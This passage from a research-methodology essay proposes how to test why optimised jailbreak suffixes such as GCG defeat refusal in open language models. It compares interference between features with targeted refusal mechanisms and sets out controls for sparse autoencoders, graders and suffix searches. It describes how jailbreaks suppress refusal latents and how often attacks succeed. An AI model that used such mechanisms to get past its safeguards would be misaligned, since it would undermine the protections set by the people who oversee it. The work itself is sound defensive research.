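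Someone must still judge whether two latents are related in meaning, and people who know the result can easily find a connection. Two language models reviewed Gong and colleagues' pairs and found no relation between a latent for Beethoven and one for frustration. The researchers, who knew that the two overlapped, suggested that Beethoven's deafness might link them. They may be right, but a similar explanation could connect almost any latent to refusal.

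Raters should therefore label the latents before anyone calculates the overlaps. They should see passages that activate each latent, because short descriptions can be misleading. They should not know which suffixes activate it or whether those suffixes work. The sample should include latents that no suffix activates and latents that overlap with refusal in either direction, so that raters can't guess the answer from the selection.

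The raters also need to agree more often than they would by chance. The two models that reviewed Gong and colleagues' pairs gave the same answer 80.9% of the time. But one called 9.5% of the pairs related and the other 26.8%, so they would have agreed on about 69% even if they had assigned labels at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.41 for pairs from Pythia-70M and 0.22 for pairs from GPT-2 Small.

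Labelling mistakes would favour the interference account if raters missed a latent's learned connection to refusal, because its contribution would be added to the unrelated sum. The experimenter should therefore repeat the calculation, counting a latent as unrelated only if every rater and every test of its behaviour agrees. If most of the fall in refusal still comes from unrelated latents, mislabelling is unlikely to explain the result. If their share shrinks as the definition tightens, much of the apparent interference probably came from learned connections.

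## Confounds common to all the tests, and the controls they call for

Mislabelled latents mostly affect the test based on overlaps. Other problems affect several tests at once, and if one of them biases every result towards the same explanation, agreement between the tests is only weak evidence for that explanation.

### Dictionaries on unfamiliar text

Researchers usually train SAEs on ordinary text, often using a model without chat training. The tests apply these SAEs to gibberish inside a chat prompt.

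In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how unusual text affects the number of active latents. They trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on simple children's stories almost free of spelling mistakes, then trained SAEs on its activations. When they put one typo in every word without changing the length of the text, the number of different latents that fired rose by nearly 30%. Reconstruction error also tended to rise. These texts were unrelated to jailbreaks, so a jailbreak suffix could raise L0 just because it is unusual text.

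A better SAE might not remove this effect, because typos disturb the model itself. Misspelling 5% of the words in MMLU questions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% with no SAE in place. Experimenters would still need to compare successful suffixes with failed ones that are equally strange.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026, *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*) substituted SAE reconstructions for a model's activations and used the resulting performance to calculate an upper limit on the original model's prediction error. They counted the limit as informative if it was below the error of a uniform guess. In three models, the limit remained informative when they replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones, but not when they replaced all of them. We can learn little about SAEs from the second result, because no model can predict uniformly random tokens better than a uniform guess,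 so the limit would have been uninformative even with a perfect SAE.

Their results on ordinary web text are more worrying. With an SAE reconstruction at layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, the model's top prediction stayed the same only 36% of the time, compared with 67% at layer 30 and zero at layer 8. They kept 64 latents per token in an SAE designed to keep 192, which probably exaggerates the damage, and the results for GPT-2 Small depended much less on the layer. Even so, a suffix that fails under reconstruction at a middle layer may fail because the whole model has stopped working properly.

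The mismatch between base and chat models can affect refusal in particular. When Yeo and colleagues passed Gemma 2 2B's refusal direction through an SAE from the base model, the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original. After the SAE was trained further on chat conversations, the similarity rose to 0.98, and the share of the reconstruction's squared length orthogonal to the refusal direction fell from 26% to 4%. Both versions of the SAE preserved the model's text predictions about equally well, so the usual quality check would have missed the difference.

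The text used to train an SAE may matter more than whether it is trained on the base or chat version of the model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* found that SAEs trained on a base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than SAEs trained on a chat model with general text.

Saiyed and colleagues used base-model SAEs for Gemma and chat-model SAEs for Llama, and do not specify whether their Gemma models had chat training. Substitution cut the success of existing GCG suffixes by 87% and 88% of its original value in the two smaller Gemma models, and by 55% and 58% in the two Llama models. This difference would be expected if mismatched SAEs do extra damage, but mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. Suffix success fell by only 48% in the largest Gemma model, and a different set of chat-model SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B stopped nearly every suffix.

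Other researchers also use SAEs across versions of a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied an SAE from the GPT-4o base model to conversations with later versions of GPT-4o. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found that transfer works well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model but not for the first Gemma 2B, so experimenters have to check each pair of models.

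Most of these errors bias results toward the interference account. Strange text inflates the count of active latents, and poor SAE reconstructions stop suffixes from working. Chat training might also make a latent for an unrelated concept part of refusal, so a label based on the model before chat training would put it in the wrong group. The count could also be too low, because the SAE may have no latents for some weak features. Head patching needs no SAE, so its agreement with another test is stronger evidence than agreement between two tests that use the same SAE.

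The remedy requires fairly little training. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* also reports that further training on 5 million chat activations made a base SAE competitive with one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. An experimenter could likewise train the SAE further on a mixture of chat prompts, random strings and failed suffixes, leaving out suffixes from any search that the tests will use. They should then report reconstruction error separately for the request, the suffix and the chat-template tokens, and check how well the SAE preserves the refusal direction.

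Experimenters should also check their chosen refusal latents on a second kind of prompt. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found latents in Gemma 2 that could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions across several datasets, but the standard method of choosing latents missed them. If the chosen refusal latents work only on plain requests, the tests may count changes in refusal as changes in unrelated latents.

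### Graders and broken answers

In Saiyed and colleagues' test of 1,500 readable jailbreak prompts, the measured effect of the SAEs depended heavily on the grader. The SAEs reduced the average success rate by a relative 31% according to the HarmBench classifier, but by only 8% according to WildGuard, another safety classifier. According to a check for refusal phrases, the success rate was 96.0% without the SAEs and 96.9% with them.

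With the SAEs in place, at least 80% of the answers contained none of the listed refusal phrases and were not harmful according to the HarmBench classifier. These answers may have included refusals in other words, harmless replies and nonsense.

Yeo and colleagues give examples of the last problem. When they suppressed refusal latents in Llama 3.1 8B too strongly, the model answered one harmful request by repeating the word "the" and another with ordinary advice on starting a small business. A phrase check and the safety classifier LlamaGuard both counted such answers as successful jailbreaks, but the HarmBench classifier did not.

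Counting nonsense as either a failed or a successful jailbreak can bias the results. Suppose an SAE is inserted during 100 successful jailbreaks, and the model then refuses 30 times, writes nonsense 50 times and gives a harmful answer 20 times. A strict classifier that counts only harmful answers as successes would score 80 attacks as defeated, although refusal returned in only 30. This error favours the interference account, which predicts that inserting the SAE will restore refusal. A lenient grader can favour the targeted-mechanism account instead. If disabling attention heads makes the model write nonsense and the grader counts it as compliance, those heads will appear to control refusal.

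Measuring the model's preference for refusal at the first token avoids these classifiers but can miss a refusal that comes later in the answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues found failed GCG attacks in which the model began by agreeing to help and then refused. The experimenter should record the first-token measure and also sort full answers into refusals, harmful answers, harmless or irrelevant answers, and incoherent text. Every test that tries to undo a jailbreak should use the return of refusal as its main outcome.

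Two people who do not know how each answer was produced should label a sample from every condition, so that the experimenter can report each automatic grader's error rate by condition. An overall rate is not enough because a grader that is reliable on fluent answers may fail on the broken ones that only some conditions produce.

### Traits of the search

A suffix exists because a search found it and kept it. Its unusual properties may have helped the search without helping the jailbreak.

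Saiyed and colleagues' comparison of shared latents contains a likely example. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average overlap between the strongest latents of two texts was 0.28 for random texts, 0.37 for GCG suffixes and 0.46 for BEAST suffixes. The similarity probably comes from how the search builds its strings rather than from shared latents that cause jailbreaks, because the BEAST suffixes, which overlapped most, mostly did no better than the request alone.

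This confound can favour either account. A search on one model may find suffixes that rely on accidental overlaps between features that other jailbreaks never use, which would make interference look more important than it usually is. GCG scores suffixes by how the answer begins, so it may select those that act on the tokens just before the answer. That could explain part of why Ben-Tov and colleagues found the effect concentrated there.

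Here too, the main control is a failed suffix from the same search. Ben-Tov and colleagues also used random suffixes as failures in their patching experiment, and a study should report these two kinds of failure separately. It should also match successful and failed suffixes by how long the search had run, because successful suffixes may tend to come from later steps, and later suffixes may differ from earlier ones in other ways.

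A second comparison can hold the suffix constant and compare the requests on which it succeeds with those on which it fails. Even the strongest suffixes in Ben-Tov and colleagues' collection failed on many requests, so they can be compared this way. This removes every difference between suffixes but introduces differences between requests. Testing every suffix on every request allows both comparisons, and a measurement that predicts success in both is unlikely to be an artifact of the search that produced the suffixes.

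The experimenter should also repeat the tests with suffixes from a search method other than GCG. These suffixes must succeed more often than the requests alone, which rules out most of the BEAST suffixes described above. If GCG suffixes act through three heads and the other method's suffixes act through fifty, then acting through so few heads is specific to GCG suffixes and not general to optimised suffixes.

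### How far results from GCG extend

Results for GCG differ between studies, even on models with the same names. Yeo and colleagues found it ineffective on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Saiyed and colleagues found that it worked about half the time on these models, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found many working suffixes for Gemma. The studies may have used different searches, graders and model versions.

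The experiments on how suffixes work need access to a model's weights and activations, and nearly all of them used open models with at most 72 billion parameters. They cannot show whether such suffixes still work on the leading models of late 2026 or, if they do, whether they work in the same way. A developer with that access to a leading model could run the tests on it, first checking whether the suffixes raise the success rate at all.

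Readable jailbreaks also help show how far the results extend. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests reworded to sound innocent with plainly harmful versions that the model refused. When the rewording worked, refusal latents were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less in Llama. When it failed, the reductions were only 18% and 10%. Readable suffixes that presented the request as fiction or satire reduced activity by 72% and 35%.

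Rewording and readable suffixes therefore weaken the refusal latents by similar amounts. They could still do so by different routes, since any successful jailbreak has to stop refusal somehow. Yeo and colleagues also found that once a word such as "fictional" had weakened the refusal latents, suppressing latents for harmful content had little further effect. The word may act through the same route as those latents, or there may have been little refusal activity left to remove.

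Suresh and colleagues ran nearly 10,000 readable jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B and counted the active latents (L0) at the last token of each prompt. L0 was consistently higher for the jailbreaks that worked. They also picked the 100 latents most correlated with success. An average of 10.2 of these were active in successful jailbreaks and 5.3 in failed ones, but choosing latents this way makes such a gap almost inevitable.

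The higher overall L0 fits the interference account's prediction but doesn't clearly support it. The increase appears even in readable jailbreaks, whose meaning is an obvious alternative explanation for their success. If successful GCG suffixes also activate more latents than failed ones, the cause could be something common to all successful jailbreaks, such as preparation to answer. The prompts also contained different requests, which could explain part of the difference.

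Suresh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model so that its latents on successful jailbreaks moved towards their average values on failed ones. The jailbreak success rate on new prompts fell from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss on MMLU and no increase in refusals of harmless requests. This is a promising defence, but because it trains the model to reproduce the state in which it refuses, it would probably work whether the extra latents caused the jailbreaks or merely accompanied them.

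Any test of GCG suffixes should include readable jailbreaks and report their results separately. A result that appears in both groups may reflect compliance in general, and only differences between the groups can show what is specific to optimised suffixes.

### Varying superposition directly

None of the language-model experiments described so far changes how crowded the features are. A stronger experiment would vary the crowding and measure whether suffixes become easier or harder to find. Experimenters should be able to do this in small models they train from scratch.

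Suresh and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream on 650 million tokens of children's stories. An experimenter could train similar models to write a story on request but refuse certain harmless subjects, such as dragons. A jailbreak would be a string that gets such a model to write about dragons anyway.

Widening the residual stream is one way to reduce crowding. The table assumes random feature directions and uses the running example, in which the suffix has to lower the refusal readout by 1.0 with features active at 0.5.

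| Width | Typical overlap | Features needed if every overlap opposes refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.088 | 23 |
| 512 | 0.044 | 46 |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 91 |

If suffixes work through interference, then in wider models they should need more features, and a search of fixed length should succeed less often. If suffixes instead act on a few learned refusal features, width should matter much less.

Wider models also tend to be more capable. To control for this, the experimenter could stop training each model at the same prediction error and match the models' refusal rates and the average strength of their refusal readouts. But stopping a wide model early might leave its refusal training less settled, and the model may stay just as crowded if it uses its extra dimensions to store more features.

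A more precise method keeps the width fixed. The experimenter could add several hundred invented words to the stories, each with its own meaning, so that the training text determines many of the features in advance. A training penalty would keep the directions for these words orthogonal to the refusal direction in one group of models, and to an arbitrary direction in the other. Both groups would lose about the same amount of space, but the penalty would protect refusal from overlap only in the first. This extends the toy experiment in which Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction separate from the rest.

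The interference account predicts that suffixes made from the invented words will work much less often in the protected group. A null result could mean that the model moved refusal to another direction or that interference occurs inside the attention heads. To check these possibilities, the experimenter would need to recalculate the refusal direction after training and measure overlaps in the heads as well.

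Suresh and colleagues' small model reads text one character at a time, which gives a search far fewer tokens to choose from than a normal vocabulary. A model that refuses only requests about dragons may also learn a simple keyword rule, and the experiment would then favour the targeted account by design. Using ordinary tokens and a varied set of forbidden subjects would help with both problems. Even a clear result in a small model would show only that crowding can make suffixes work, because larger models may have other weaknesses that are easier to exploit.

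### One design for all four tests

Existing studies use different models, suffixes and graders, so a disagreement between two tests could come from any of these differences. A combined experiment would run all four tests on the same prompts.

Gemma 2 2B is practical because graded GCG suffixes and suitable SAEs already exist for it. The experimenter would add suffixes from a second search, readable jailbreaks and random strings, and pair them all with the same requests. The SAE should let L0 (the number of active features) vary, which excludes TopK SAEs, and should be trained further on chat text.

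Each test would give every successful suffix one score. The table lists the two main accounts' predictions for each score and the result that would make that score unusable.

| Measurement | Many small overlaps | A few refusal-related features | Unusable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents to reset before refusal returns | Dozens | A handful | Resetting all of them does not restore refusal |
| Substitution, compared with matched error | Fails only with the SAE | Works with both | The suffix fails with both |
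| Heads that carry the effect | More than ordinary refusal uses | No more than ordinary refusal uses | Outputs from a harmless prompt also restore refusal |
| Share of the fall in refusal from unrelated latents | Most | Little | The error term is large |

Scoring the same suffixes on all four tests makes it possible to check whether the results agree, which separate studies cannot do. Under the interference account, suffixes that need many resets should also fail under substitution and weaken refusal mainly through unrelated latents. Mixed scores could indicate a few strong accidental overlaps or a learned mechanism with many parts.

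The experimenter should use half of the searches to choose layers, rank latents and heads, and set cut-offs for "dozens" and "most". Before analysing the other half, they should publish these choices, their predictions, and their rules for excluding data and for treating heads that compensate for one another.

The data have to be divided by search, not by suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues' 300 GCG searches would leave 150 for the final analysis. If half of those searches showed an effect, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. Treating their 600 or so suffixes as independent would wrongly reduce it to 4 points.

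The experimenter should also try the tests on artificial jailbreaks with a known cause. One version adds a single vector opposed to refusal at the chat-template tokens. The other adds 40 unrelated latent directions that each oppose refusal slightly, scaled to lower the readout by the same amount. Head patching needs a separate check, in which the experimenter changes the outputs of either three heads or a hundred. The experimenter should repair or drop any test that gives both versions the same score before analyzing real suffixes.
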